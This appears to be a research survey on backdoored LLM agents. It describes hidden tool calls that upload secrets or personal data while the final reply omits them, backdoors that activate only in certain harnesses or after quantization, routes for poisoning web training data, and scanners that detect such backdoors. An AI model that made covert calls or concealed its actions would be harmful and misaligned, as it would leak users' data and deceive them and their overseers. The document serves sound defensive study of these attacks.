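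The harm a backdoored model can do depends on what its harness allows. Without tools, it can only print the text of a call. Syros and colleagues write that harnesses commonly have the same permissions as the user, in which case the call can do almost anything the user could do from a keyboard.

### Where the trigger can be

Yang and colleagues divide agent backdoors into three types by where the trigger is and whether the final result changes. In their notation, ta_i is the model's thought and action at step i, and ta_N is its final answer. A hat marks any part of the training example that the attacker has altered.

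| Type | Poisoned training example | Trigger | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-Attack | $(\hat{q}, \dots, ta_j, \widehat{ta}_{j+1}, \dots, \widehat{ta}_N)$ | In the user's request | Changed |
| Observation-Attack | $(q, \dots, ta_j, \widehat{ta}_{j+1}, \dots, \widehat{ta}_N)$ | In a tool's result | Changed |
| Thought-Attack | $(q, \widehat{ta}_1, \dots, \widehat{ta}_{N-1}, ta_N)$ | A kind of request, such as translation | Unchanged |

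The marker file is an example of a Thought-Attack, because the steps change and the answer does not.

Yang and colleagues tested the first two types on a shopping agent built on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using 50 poisoned examples for each. In the Query-Attack, a request for sneakers made the agent search only for Adidas products in all 100 tests. In the Observation-Attack, the agent searched normally but bought Adidas sneakers if they appeared in the results. It did this in 78% of tests, compared with 7% for a model trained on the same number of extra clean examples. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model learns to respond to a trigger less easily when it is in a tool's result than when it is in the request.

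Both attacks changed which product the agent bought rather than adding an extra action. The agents still completed a purchase in 94% and 89% of the tasks, slightly more often than the models trained on clean examples. But the score for how well the purchase matched the request fell from 61.8 to 48.3 in the Query-Attack and from 54.8 to 40.0 in the Observation-Attack.

In the Thought-Attack, the translation backdoor described earlier, the agent always uses the attacker's chosen service. Yang and colleagues measured how often the agent used only that service and how often it called the service at least once. One call is enough if the attacker only wants to see the text. If the agent calls the chosen service once but uses another for the translation, the attacker has inserted a call without replacing any others. The backdoored agents completed about as many tasks as the clean one.

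Coding agents are a natural target for triggers in tool results because they read many files that other people wrote. In an example from Syros and colleagues, a user asks an agent to find unfinished notes in a project. A search result contains the trigger, so the agent makes the attacker's tool call alongside its next search. Its final reply mentions only the notes.

*BackdoorAgent* compares attacks on an agent's planning, the memory it retrieves information from, and its tools. For GPT models, it reports average attack success rates of 43.58%, 77.97% and 60.28% respectively. The abstract calls these rates "trigger persistence", which could be mistaken for a measure of how long a trigger survives from step to step.

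These averages combine very different results. The planning figure comes from one attack on two models and three tasks: answering questions, writing code and driving. The tool figure combines an attack that succeeded about 88% of the time with another that succeeded about 33%. The averages also leave out a web-browsing task, where no attack succeeded more than 9% of the time on the one GPT model tested.

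Most of these attacks are closer to prompt injection than to a backdoor in the model. The researchers wrapped one part of the agent in software that altered its plan, its retrieved memories or its tool results, without retraining the GPT models. The comparison is useful evidence about where hostile text has the most influence, but it provides little evidence about how easily someone could train a backdoor into the model.

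### Does the task still succeed?

Wang and colleagues planted backdoors in three models with 6 to 13 billion parameters by poisoning half of the training data. They then tested the models as agents that operate a computer, browse the web and shop. The agents took the attacker's action in at least 85% of tests with the trigger and in none without it.

The researchers also scored how often the agents took the right steps apart from the attacker's. On the computer tasks, the backdoored agents averaged 53% with the trigger and 67% without it. The score probably compares each agent's steps with the attacker's version of the task, because the original models, which had no backdoor, scored 0% on the triggered version and about 69% on the normal one. If so, the score doesn't show how often the user's task succeeded, and the lower average with the trigger may not mean that the extra action disrupted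 the task.

*SilentCall* has a clearer measurement. Pallakonda and colleagues generated about 9,500 conversations in which an assistant performs software-engineering tasks by running shell commands, and made two copies of each. In the clean copy, the system message, which contains the developer's instructions to the model, gives a date before 2026. In the poisoned copy, the year is 2026 and the assistant makes an extra call after the correct one. This call uploads the computer's environment variables, which are stored values that often include passwords and access keys. An invented result then confirms the upload. The copies are otherwise identical.

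The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, open-weight models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on both copies of 3,181 conversations. They then gave some of the models a round of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and training favours those that score well. This produced three backdoored versions of each model. They tested every version on 1,000 requests from conversations kept out of training, once with the 2026 date and once with an earlier date.

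| Share of test cases | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra call, with the trigger | 99.6–99.7% | 99.7–99.9% |
| Extra call, without the trigger | 0–0.3% | 0.3–0.6% |
| Correct call alongside the extra one | 96.2% | 95.2–97.0% |
| Reply mentions the extra call | 0% | 0% |
| Correct call, without the trigger | 88.0–88.7% | 89.0–89.7% |

These results are for greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Models trained only on the clean copies never made the extra call. They made the correct call in about 88% of untriggered cases, so the poisoned data did not make the models worse at normal tool calls.

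In the remaining 3% to 5% of cases where the extra call appeared, it appeared alone, which Pallakonda and colleagues consider the easiest case to notice. Even after making the right call, the model could still fail to complete the task by misreading the result. The two measures of correct calls probably differ in strictness, since it would otherwise be odd for the same models to make the correct call more often with the trigger on the same requests.

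Reinforcement learning hardly changed the results in the table, so ordinary fine-tuning was enough to plant the backdoor. Standard benchmarks did not reveal it. The backdoored 8B models' average score over 18 benchmarks stayed within a percentage point of the original model's. The backdoored 4B models lost about 6 points, but the version trained only on clean copies lost 7.

In *BackdoorAgent*, the clearest case of an attack after which the agent can still complete its task is GPT-5-mini writing code. One memory attack produced the attacker's behaviour in 90.7% of triggered runs, and the agent solved the task in 86.0% of all triggered runs, compared with 81.8% without an attack. At least 76.7% of triggered runs therefore included both. The attack poisoned the agent's memory and left the model unmodified, but the result suggests that harmful actions and successful work can also occur together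 in more capable models.

### Why the reply leaves out the call

When Pallakonda and colleagues put the extra call and its result in the context, the original Qwen3 models told the user about the upload in more than 90% of their replies, but the backdoored models had learned to leave it out.

They learned this from the unchanged replies. Write a for the correct call, r for the extra call, o for the results of both and y for the final reply. Leaving aside the rest of the conversation, the loss on a poisoned example is

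$$-\log P(a \mid x^*) - \log P(r \mid x^*, a) - \log P(y \mid x^*, a, r, o).$$

There is no term for the tool results o, because they come from outside the model and training only adjusts the probabilities of the model's own text. The reply y comes from the clean copy of the conversation, where nothing was uploaded. Each poisoned example therefore contains an upload, a confirmation that it worked, and a reply that mentions neither.

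The earlier analysis of the training loss measured how much harder the normal answer becomes after the target text. For the marker before "Paris", this excess Δ was about 0.6. Here it is larger. Before training, replies that leave out the upload have less than 10% of the probability between them, whereas without an upload almost every reply leaves it out. If the upload changes nothing else about the reply, the average excess is at least

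$$\log\frac{1}{0.1} \approx 2.3.$$

The extra tool call gives the model something to report, which would normally change its reply, so training has to remove that effect. If the attacker rewrote the training replies to mention the upload, the backdoored model would make the same calls and then tell the user about them.

The reinforcement learning stage gave models a small incentive not to mention the extra call, by halving one part of their score on a triggered example if the reply mentioned it. This can't explain why the models didn't mention the call, because those that had only ordinary fine-tuning never mentioned it either.

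With no mentions in about 1,000 triggered replies, the true rate for such requests is probably below about 0.3%. Pallakonda and colleagues also raised the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. The average rate of mentions stayed below 0.4% even at the highest temperature they tried. They searched the replies for text that identifies the upload and checked the matches by hand, so they could have missed a vague remark such as "I also backed up your settings".

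This result means that a user can't rely on an agent's summary of what it did. The extra call still appears in the harness's record of tool calls, where a monitor can look for it.

### A call that looks like a search

Even someone who reads the record of tool calls may miss the attacker's action if it resembles the agent's normal work. Back-Reveal, the attack in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026), uses two kinds of call that many agents already make, one to look up stored details about the user and the other to send requests to websites.

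When the trigger appears, the agent reads the user's details from memory. It then sends the attacker's server a web request that looks like a search for documentation, with the details encoded in the address, and answers the question. Neither call is suspicious by itself, since an assistant has good reasons to look up a user's preferences and to search the web, but the second call contains private details from the first.

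The triggers are combinations of one to five ordinary words from a field such as livestreaming, Alzheimer's care or computer science homework. Users set off the backdoor just by asking the kind of question they chose the assistant for.

Zhang and Pei fine-tuned three open-weight models with 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters. The models made the two calls in the right order in 94.3% to 98.8% of triggered tests. On 5,000 general questions, they did so at most 1.2% of the time when the trigger was one word and at most 0.3% when it was longer. Few general questions would resemble the triggers, so this test doesn't show how often the backdoor would activate on related questions that lack one of the trigger words. Scores on a standard test of conversation fell by less than 1%.

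The poisoned examples included helpful answers, and Zhang and Pei write that the attack leaves almost no sign in the visible reply. But their success rate for the attack depends only on the tool calls. Unlike Pallakonda and colleagues, they did not report how often the replies mentioned the attacker's action. The calls ran in an isolated test system (a sandbox) with invented user data.

The attacker's server can also influence what the agent does next, because the agent reads the server's response as a search result. The server can return accurate information written so that the agent asks the user for more personal details. This combines a backdoor with a prompt injection, although the injected text contains no explicit instruction. In tests of this step, text that only hinted at the details got past the search ranking and one of two security filters 81% to 87% of the time, compared with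 27% to 40% for text that openly asked for them.

Zhang and Pei estimate that five turns of conversation could leak about eight of ten personal details. They calculated this from the rates for separate steps, assuming that the user keeps answering and the trigger stays in the conversation. They call it an upper bound. Real users may change the subject or refuse to answer.

### Reasoning that gives the backdoor away

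Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, and a backdoor may show up there even if it isn't visible in the reply. The poisoned examples in *Kerkoporta* include reasoning that explicitly mentions the trigger and the plan to make the attacker's call. The reasoning after the call mentions that the call was made and that the model will continue with the task.

Syros and colleagues included these statements because the backdoor hardly worked without them. They tested Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on five public software projects that were not in the training data. With the statements, the agents carried out one of the attacker's actions in 94.8% of triggered tests on the smaller model and 84.1% on the larger. Without them, the rates fell to 1.0% and 0%.

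On tasks similar to the training examples, removing the statements cut the smaller model's success rate from 85.9% to 1.6%, but the larger model still carried out the action 60.9% of the time. The larger model had apparently learned to link the attacker's call to familiar situations, but not a rule that worked elsewhere. Syros and colleagues suggest that even larger models might learn the backdoor without explicit reasoning.

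This is a weakness in the attack, because anyone who reads the reasoning will find the backdoor described in plain words. It is less clear whether a backdoor like SilentCall would show up this way. Pallakonda and colleagues counted mentions in the reply and recommend that future tests check the reasoning too.

The reasoning after the call also helps the agent stop, because the trigger could otherwise make it repeat the call on every turn. For truncating attacks, Syros and colleagues therefore add a turn in which the model writes that it has made the call and ends its work. For interleaving attacks, they keep the rest of the normal conversation and train the model on all of it, so it learns to finish the task.

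### Beyond the attacker's own examples

*SilentCall* tested models on new conversations from the same generator that produced the training data. Results from *Kerkoporta* suggest that such tests can make a backdoor look more reliable than it would be in use. With half as much poisoned data as in the tests above, the coding agents carried out the attacker's action on 86% to 100% of familiar triggered tasks. On the five public projects, the averages for different models and actions ranged from 33% to 63%. With the full amount of poisoned data, the averages on those projects rose to 84% to 95%.

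Syros and colleagues used three actions: deleting the agent's working files, leaking the user's later commands, and opening the computer to remote control. They counted an attack as successful only if the action took effect in the test environment, which is stronger evidence than a call that only appears in the model's output. But the measure does not include whether the user's task also succeeded, which *SilentCall* at least partly covers.

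Planting the backdoor made the models worse at ordinary coding. On TerminalBench-Lite, a set of tasks that an agent performs by typing commands, the smaller model's score fell from 31.0% to 24.1%. Twelve steps of reinforcement learning on normal tasks raised it to 35.6%, so a user choosing between the original and backdoored versions by this benchmark would pick the backdoored one. The backdoor remained after this training, and the attack success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2%. The larger model recovered less well, reaching 36.5% after 22 steps, compared with 40.9% before the attack.

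The attack also depends on the harness, because the attacker's call has to fit the tools the harness provides. Syros and colleagues took their training examples from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then ran the same backdoored models in two other harnesses without retraining them.

| Harness | Attack success, 4B model | Attack success, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 97.0% | 91.0% |
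| Pi | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| Codex CLI | 37.3% | 63.0% |

Pi runs shell commands through a tool much like the one in Claude Code. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, expects the command in a different form, which probably explains the larger drop. The models failed to make the call at all more often than they got the attacker's command wrong, which was rare.

None of the studies that trained a backdoor into an agent's model used a model with more than 20 billion parameters, and *SilentCall* tested only one action and one trigger on two sizes of one model family. Larger models might learn the same behaviour more easily, or they might be more likely to refuse a harmful call or report it to the user. *BackdoorAgent* tested larger commercial models, but its attacks left their parameters unchanged, so its results don't show how such models would respond to backdoor training.

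An attacker can also deliberately make the backdoor depend on the harness. Syros and colleagues trained models to respond to the trigger only when the list of available tools included a tool specific to Claude Code. With that tool on the list, the attack succeeded 62.8% of the time on the smaller model and 95.0% on the larger. When they removed the tool or ran the models in Pi, the attack never succeeded, even with the trigger present. A developer who tested such a model in a different harness could use the exact trigger and see nothing unusual.

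## Who could plant one, and with how much data?

The publisher of a model is in the best position to plant a backdoor, because it controls all of the training. Most other attackers can only add or alter some of the training data, so their success depends on how many poisoned examples the backdoor needs. A few hundred are enough for some simple behaviours, even in a very large training set. Results for more complicated behaviours vary widely.

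### What each attacker controls

| Attacker | Controls | Does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher of a fine-tuned model | The training data, the training method and the finished model | How people run the model and what they ask it |
| Contributor to a training set | Some examples, including the answers | The other examples and any later training |
| Data labeller | Which answers training rewards, and sometimes their wording | Other labellers' choices and the training method |
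| Someone who posts text on the web | Text on some web pages | Whether that text reaches the training data |
| Someone who repackages a model | The copy that users download | The original model |

Anyone can upload a fine-tuned model to a public site. Pallakonda and colleagues write that such models get thousands of downloads with little scrutiny beyond their benchmark scores. A publisher can also upload an adapter, a small set of parameter changes that users add to a model they already have.

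An outside contributor has to keep the share of poisoned data low to avoid alerting the developer. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* points out that a malicious publisher has no such limit and could poison most or all of the data. Researchers have mostly tested defences with at most 5% of the data poisoned, so a defence that works in those tests may fail against such a publisher.

Developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and an attacker could get a job with one. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) mentions this route but says its feasibility is less well studied than that of poisoning the web. A contractor who writes whole answers could include both the target text and the normal continuation, which is all an insertion backdoor needs.

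A labeller may have less control. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites earlier attacks in which poisoned feedback taught a model to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger appeared. Those are steering backdoors, and an insertion backdoor would probably be harder to plant for a labeller who only compares answers, because the target text has to appear in an answer before they can prefer it.

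### Backdoors that appear after compression

Models usually store each parameter as a 16-bit number. Quantization rounds these numbers to fewer bits, often eight or four, so that the model fits on a smaller computer. Four bits can represent only 16 values. If 0.10 is one of them, parameters of 0.09 and 0.11 might both become 0.10. Two models that behave differently at full precision can therefore become identical after quantization.

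An attacker can publish a model that behaves normally until someone compresses it. Liu and Yan (2026) tested this in *AGENTQ* on six tool-calling models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The target behaviours were choosing the wrong tool, changing a value in a tool call, and adding an advertisement.

At full precision, the models never showed the target behaviour on the triggered test inputs. After compression, they showed it 76% to 100% of the time, and mostly more than 94%. They still did nearly as well as the original models on ordinary tasks. These rates are for whichever of three compression formats gave the highest rate for each model and behaviour, so a user who chose a different format might see a lower one.

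In one demonstration, two servers loaded the same model file. The model behaved normally on the server that ran it at 16 bits, but carried out the attacker's action in every test on the server that compressed it to 4 bits.

In *AGENTQ*, the attacker publishes the model and the victim compresses it. Someone who repackages another developer's model could instead fine-tune it on poisoned data, compress it themselves and upload it as a convenient smaller copy. They would not need Liu and Yan's method, because users of the copy might never see a full-precision version. Their main advantage would be that users trust the original developer. Liu and Yan did not test this case.

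### Count or share?

A backdoor's success might depend on the share of training examples that are poisoned or on the number of them. If the share matters, an attacker needs more poisoned examples whenever the developer adds clean data. If only the number matters, adding clean data gives no protection.

Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They increased the amount of training data roughly in proportion to model size. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output and counted the attack as successful if the rise was more than 50.

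With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack was not much weaker on the largest model, which suggests that the share of poisoned data did not determine the outcome.

They found the same pattern in other settings. They continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on data that taught it to switch from English to German, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success when the number of poisoned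 examples stayed the same.

As with the training against prompt injection, examples without the trigger probably have little effect on the link between the trigger and the target text. As a rough model, suppose each poisoned example strengthens the link by a and each clean example weakens it by b. The strength after training is then

$$N a - B b.$$

If b is almost zero, only the count matters. But b is probably not exactly zero, because further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may compensate for the extra clean data.

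Even in these experiments, the attack's success depended on more than the number of poisoned examples. Models needed more of them when many were in the same batch, the group of examples processed before each update of a model's parameters. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data to learn the backdoor.

### Getting text into the training data

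The 250-document result matters most to an attacker who can only post text on the web, because most of what they post will never be used to train a model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment posted on a random web page would end up in training data in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026).

They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. When they put their own text in place of existing comments on the stored pages, 71.9% of it survived conversion to plain text. Only 5.5% of those pages then passed filters for length, repetition, language and quality. The overall chance is

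$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or 0.13%. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and consider this feasible with automated posting.

The estimate may be too high because some sites block automated comments in ways that a stored page does not show. It also depends on the filters used for one open dataset, and large AI companies may filter their data differently.

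The inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 comments that short would plant the same backdoor. Some developers also use a model to rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish attack but kept about two-thirds of the false claims in another kind of poisoned text.

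Some published datasets are lists of web addresses, so besides posting comments, an attacker can buy addresses that have expired and put new content there. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of one large image dataset would cost about $60.

### Surviving later training

Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor straight after pre-training, but did not test whether it would survive the further training that turns a model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* for a backdoor that makes an agent write the attacker's command. They poisoned only the pre-training data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then turned the models into agents using clean data.

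With 0.1% of the pre-training data poisoned, the more effective of two triggers made the largest model write the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts. The average rate on a single try was 50.9%. With the other trigger, the model wrote the command at least once in 32 tries on 10.5% of prompts, and the average rate on a single try was 1.8%. Models trained without poisoned data never wrote the command. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

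But 0.1% was roughly half a million documents for the largest model. When Hu and colleagues used 250 documents, all five runs ended with a success rate of 0%, even with 32 tries per prompt. With 2,500 documents, the highest final rate was 1.4%.

Document length explains part of the difference from Souly and colleagues' result. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250. But even 2,500 of Hu and colleagues' documents, or about 500,000 tokens, had almost no effect. The attacker's command may be harder to learn than gibberish, or the later training may have removed a weak backdoor.

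The same number of documents also gave very different results in models of different sizes. With 50,000 documents and the less effective trigger, the final rates were 0.6% for the small model, 20.8% for the medium and 0.8% for the large. The share of documents doesn't explain this pattern either, since it fell steadily from 0.07% to 0.01% as the models grew. However, each figure comes from a single run, and much of the variation could be chance. When the researchers repeated the 0.1% attack three times on the largest model with this trigger, the rate ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

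It's unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable after later training. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with the more effective trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 92.7% for the largest. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they trained models to prefer one company to its competitor. After fine-tuning on clean data, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while their largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, kept less than 15%.

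Graf and colleagues' poisoned text had no trigger and changed the model's preference on every relevant question. Ordinary fine-tuning may disturb a general preference more than it disturbs a response to a trigger that never appears in the fine-tuning data. The two studies also used different models and training data, so this is only one possible explanation.

Neither study used a model with more than 4 billion parameters, and the largest model that Souly and colleagues pre-trained had 13 billion. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the 250-document result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that an attacker could plant complex data-stealing behaviour in a frontier model.

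### How much fine-tuning data?

Pallakonda and colleagues tested a backdoor that adds a hidden tool call, varying the number of poisoned examples separately from their share of the training data. In 161 runs, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests.

No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when these made up nearly half of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 examples. It showed no steady trend with the poisoned share of the data, which supports Souly and colleagues' conclusion that the number of poisoned examples matters most.

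Close to the threshold, the outcome depended heavily on chance. In one setting, the researchers trained four models on the same amounts of data, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. Success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%, although the training losses were almost identical. Some runs that counted as failures may therefore have had a backdoor that worked part of the time.

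Backdoored models trained on more poisoned than clean examples usually made the extra call on some ordinary requests too. Of these 27 models, 20 did so on more than 2% of untriggered requests, compared with five of the other 36. An outside contributor would rarely supply more than half of a dataset, so this limit mainly affects publishers.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that clean examples can also be necessary for a backdoor to work. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to answer in German when the user gave a certain name, varying the share of poisoned examples while keeping the training set at 30,000. The success rate peaked at 58.7% with 30% poisoned data and fell to 0% when every example was poisoned.

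With too much poisoned data, Pallakonda and colleagues' models showed the target behaviour everywhere, while the models in *Homeopathic Learning* stopped showing it. Differences in training may explain this. Pallakonda and colleagues put the extra call directly into their poisoned examples, but a poisoned prompt printed in *Homeopathic Learning* concerns a sequence of numbers, so its models seem to have learned the German indirectly.

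Li, Chen and colleagues found that the success rate of their insult backdoor approached 100% once 0.5% of the training data was poisoned. They reported only the percentage, not the number of examples. It would be 900 examples in their training set from OpenOrca, which has 180,000, and roughly 230 in the one from Stanford Alpaca, which is about a quarter of the size.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBackdoor*, trained models to recommend a particular brand. Their method succeeded 31% to 61% of the time on three models with 10 poisoned examples out of about 1,000, and 94% to 96% of the time with 200. They kept the dataset size fixed, so the number and share of poisoned examples rose together, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

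### Why the figures differ

| Study | Poisoned stage | Target behaviour | Poisoned data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pre-training | Gibberish | 250 documents | Worked at every model size |
| Hu and colleagues | Pre-training, then clean training | Attacker's command | 250 documents | 0% |
| Li, Chen and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Insult before the answer | 0.5% of examples | Close to 100% |
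| *AutoBackdoor* | Fine-tuning | Brand recommendation | 200 examples | 94–96% |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Extra tool call | Fewer than 750 examples | Never reached 90% |

A number from one row may not hold for another. As with generated code, target text is harder to plant if it is long or if the model would rarely write it without being poisoned. A model may already recommend a well-known brand sometimes, but it would hardly ever add a long command that the task does not need. An attack that aims for gibberish doesn't have to teach the model exact wording, since any nonsense counts as success.

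The studies also define success differently. Hu and colleagues counted a backdoor as successful if it worked at least once in 32 independent tries, which a backdoor that works half the time would almost certainly do. The same backdoor would count as a failure in Pallakonda and colleagues' sweep. Souly and colleagues mainly measured the average change in perplexity, which doesn't convert into a success rate.

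A poisoned example can be a short request, a long web document or a conversation with several tool calls. The model may be trained on it once or many times. For example, Li, Chen and colleagues made two passes over Alpaca, so the model was trained on each poisoned example from that dataset twice.

For insertion backdoors, the most important gap in the evidence concerns pre-training. In one study, the backdoor replaces the answer with gibberish. Hu and colleagues checked only whether the command appeared somewhere in the output. Neither study measured whether the model also gave a correct answer alongside the attacker's text, so it is unknown how many web documents an attacker would need to plant a reliable insertion backdoor in a finished assistant.

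### Real-world cases

A model download can be malicious without having a backdoor in its parameters. Some model files can contain code that runs when a user loads them, and this code can attack the computer even if the model's answers are normal. An attacker can also compromise a coding tool by changing its software or the instructions it sends to an unmodified model. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* treats backdoors in a model's parameters separately from attacks that distribute compromised files.

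Investigators could tell these cases apart by loading only the parameters into clean software and comparing the model's behaviour with and without the suspected trigger. A backdoor in the parameters should still work there, but malicious code from the file or the tool would be gone. The clean software would need the same compression format and tools as the original, because some backdoors depend on them. Investigators would also need evidence of intent, since a model can learn a strange association from ordinary data.

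Researchers planted the backdoors in the experiments described so far, and the results show what an attacker could do. The experiments did not look for deliberate backdoors in models that people already use, so they do not show whether anyone had confirmed such a case by December 2026.

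## Can it be found or removed before use?

Developers can find some backdoors before they use a model, and can remove many of them if they know enough about the trigger or the target text. No method works on every kind of backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends malware scanning as a first defence against model files that contain malicious code. Malware scanning can't detect a backdoor, however, because the backdoor is in the model's parameters rather than in code. Backdoor scanners instead look for the target text, the trigger or a side effect of the poisoned training.

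### Searching for the target text

BAIT, a scanner from 2025, can recover the attacker's target text without the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* explains that BAIT assumes a backdoored model will tend to write the rest of that text if a tester gives it an ordinary prompt followed by the text's first token.

The training loss suggests why. For a target text of m tokens, the insertion term is a sum with one part for each token:

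$$-\log P(r \mid x^*) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(r_i \mid x^*, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

The model needs the trigger to predict r₁, the start of the target text. But r₁ alone is often enough to predict r₂, the text that follows, and the clean examples do little to weaken this link if their answers rarely start with r₁. The link should be weaker when the target text starts with a common word such as "The", because the clean examples then contain many other continuations of that word.

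BAIT tries each token in the model's vocabulary as a possible r₁. It adds the token to a set of unrelated prompts, looks at short continuations and drops the tokens that lead nowhere in particular. It then extends the remaining candidates into full texts and gives each one a score, which is roughly the average probability of its tokens over n prompts:

$$Q(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=2}^{m} P(r_i \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

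A clean model forced to start its answer with "You" will continue differently for different questions. The backdoored chat models in *Simulate and Eliminate* should continue with the rest of the insult every time, which would give a score close to 1.

The scanner also has to find where the target text ends. A model with a replacement backdoor stops there, whereas one with an insertion backdoor goes on to answer the question. The answer makes the backdoor harder for users to notice, but it also helps the scanner, which can compare outputs for unrelated questions. Questions about French verbs, mountains and tax would produce the same insult followed by three different sentences, so the target text ends where the outputs start to differ.

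The scanner may misplace the boundary between the target text and the answer. If most answers begin with "The", it may include that word in the target text. Including too much of the answer can also hide the backdoor by lowering the average probability. Suppose five target tokens have a probability of 0.99 each and the next 15 tokens, which belong to the answer, average 0.4. The five tokens alone score 0.99, but all 20 together score only 0.55. A sudden fall in the model's confidence could also mark the boundary, since Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that backdoored models write their target text with abnormally high and steady confidence.

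This approach has little to find in a steering backdoor, which has no fixed target text.

### Scanning models that write code

BAIT has trouble with code for two reasons. First, harmless code can be very repetitive. After the word "month", for example, a clean model may write the same list of months whatever the prompt, and BAIT mistakes the list for target text. Second, a poisoned model can write the same weakness with different file and variable names each time, which makes the outputs look less alike than they are.

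CodeScan, the scanner that the same paper introduces, compares the structure of the code. The tester chooses a type of weakness and supplies 20 unfinished programs that a clean model would complete securely. For each candidate token, CodeScan then takes these steps:

1. It adds the token to all 20 programs and collects the model's completions.
2. It replaces details such as variable names and constants with placeholders, and groups the completions by the structure of their first line.
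3. If one group clearly dominates, it keeps that group and repeats the comparison on the next line.
4. When no group dominates any longer, it keeps the shared lines before that point as a possible target.
5. It asks another language model, GPT-5 mini, whether those lines contain the chosen weakness. If they do, it flags the model as poisoned.

One group dominates if it has more than five members and is at least twice as large as the next. If none does, CodeScan calculates the entropy of the group sizes, which is high when the completions are spread evenly:

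$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Here K is the number of groups and p_i is the share of completions in group i. The search stops if H exceeds 85% of its maximum, log₂ K. Otherwise CodeScan follows the two largest groups.

For example, if 20 completions fall into groups of 14, 4 and 2, one group is clearly the largest, so the search continues. If the next line splits them into groups of 5, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 2, the entropy is 2.50, close to the maximum of 2.58 for six groups, and CodeScan cuts the code there. This is the same boundary as before, where the shared target text ends and code that depends on the prompt begins.

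The researchers tested CodeScan on 84 poisoned and 27 clean models of about 7 billion parameters, covering three types of weakness. They gave each scanner up to six hours per model. The counts in the table are calculated from their published rates. A poisoned model counts as detected only if the scanner also recovered the right weakness.

| Scanner | Correct result, of 84 poisoned models | False alarm, of 27 clean models | Average time per poisoned model |
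|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 8 | 19 | 4.5 hours |
| BAIT with a GPT-5 mini check | 18 | 0 | 5.3 hours |
| GPT-5 mini check alone | 77 | 3 | 2.9 hours |
| CodeScan | 81 | 2 | 1.0 hour |

The rules favoured the other three scanners over CodeScan. If one of the three ran out of time, the researchers also considered what it would have found with the correct first token, but they didn't do this for CodeScan. BAIT recovered the target in only 36 of the 84 models, even when the researchers supplied the correct first token from the start.

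GPT-5 mini did nearly as well alone as within CodeScan, so much of CodeScan's accuracy seems to come from using a capable model that is told which weakness to look for, while comparing structures mainly saves time and money.

Two false alarms in 27 is a false alarm rate of about 7%. If one model in 1,000 were poisoned, a scanner with that rate would flag about 74 clean models for each poisoned one. The true rate could be quite different because the sample is small. Scanning for more types of weakness would also create more chances for false alarms.

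CodeScan missed one target when the researchers trained three different insecure versions of the same code into a single model. The missed version was also a weak attack, since it was the model's first suggestion on only one of 20 prompts with the trigger. In another test, the researchers varied the amount of poisoned data, looking for a level at which the attack would work well and CodeScan would fail. They found none, although they tested only one model and one type of weakness.

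For an insertion backdoor, the larger problem with CodeScan is that the tester must name the weakness in advance. A line that writes a marker to a log could appear in every completion and pass the first four steps, but GPT-5 mini would probably reject it in the fifth. Like static analysis, CodeScan is better suited to finding substituted code than added code.

### Searching for the trigger
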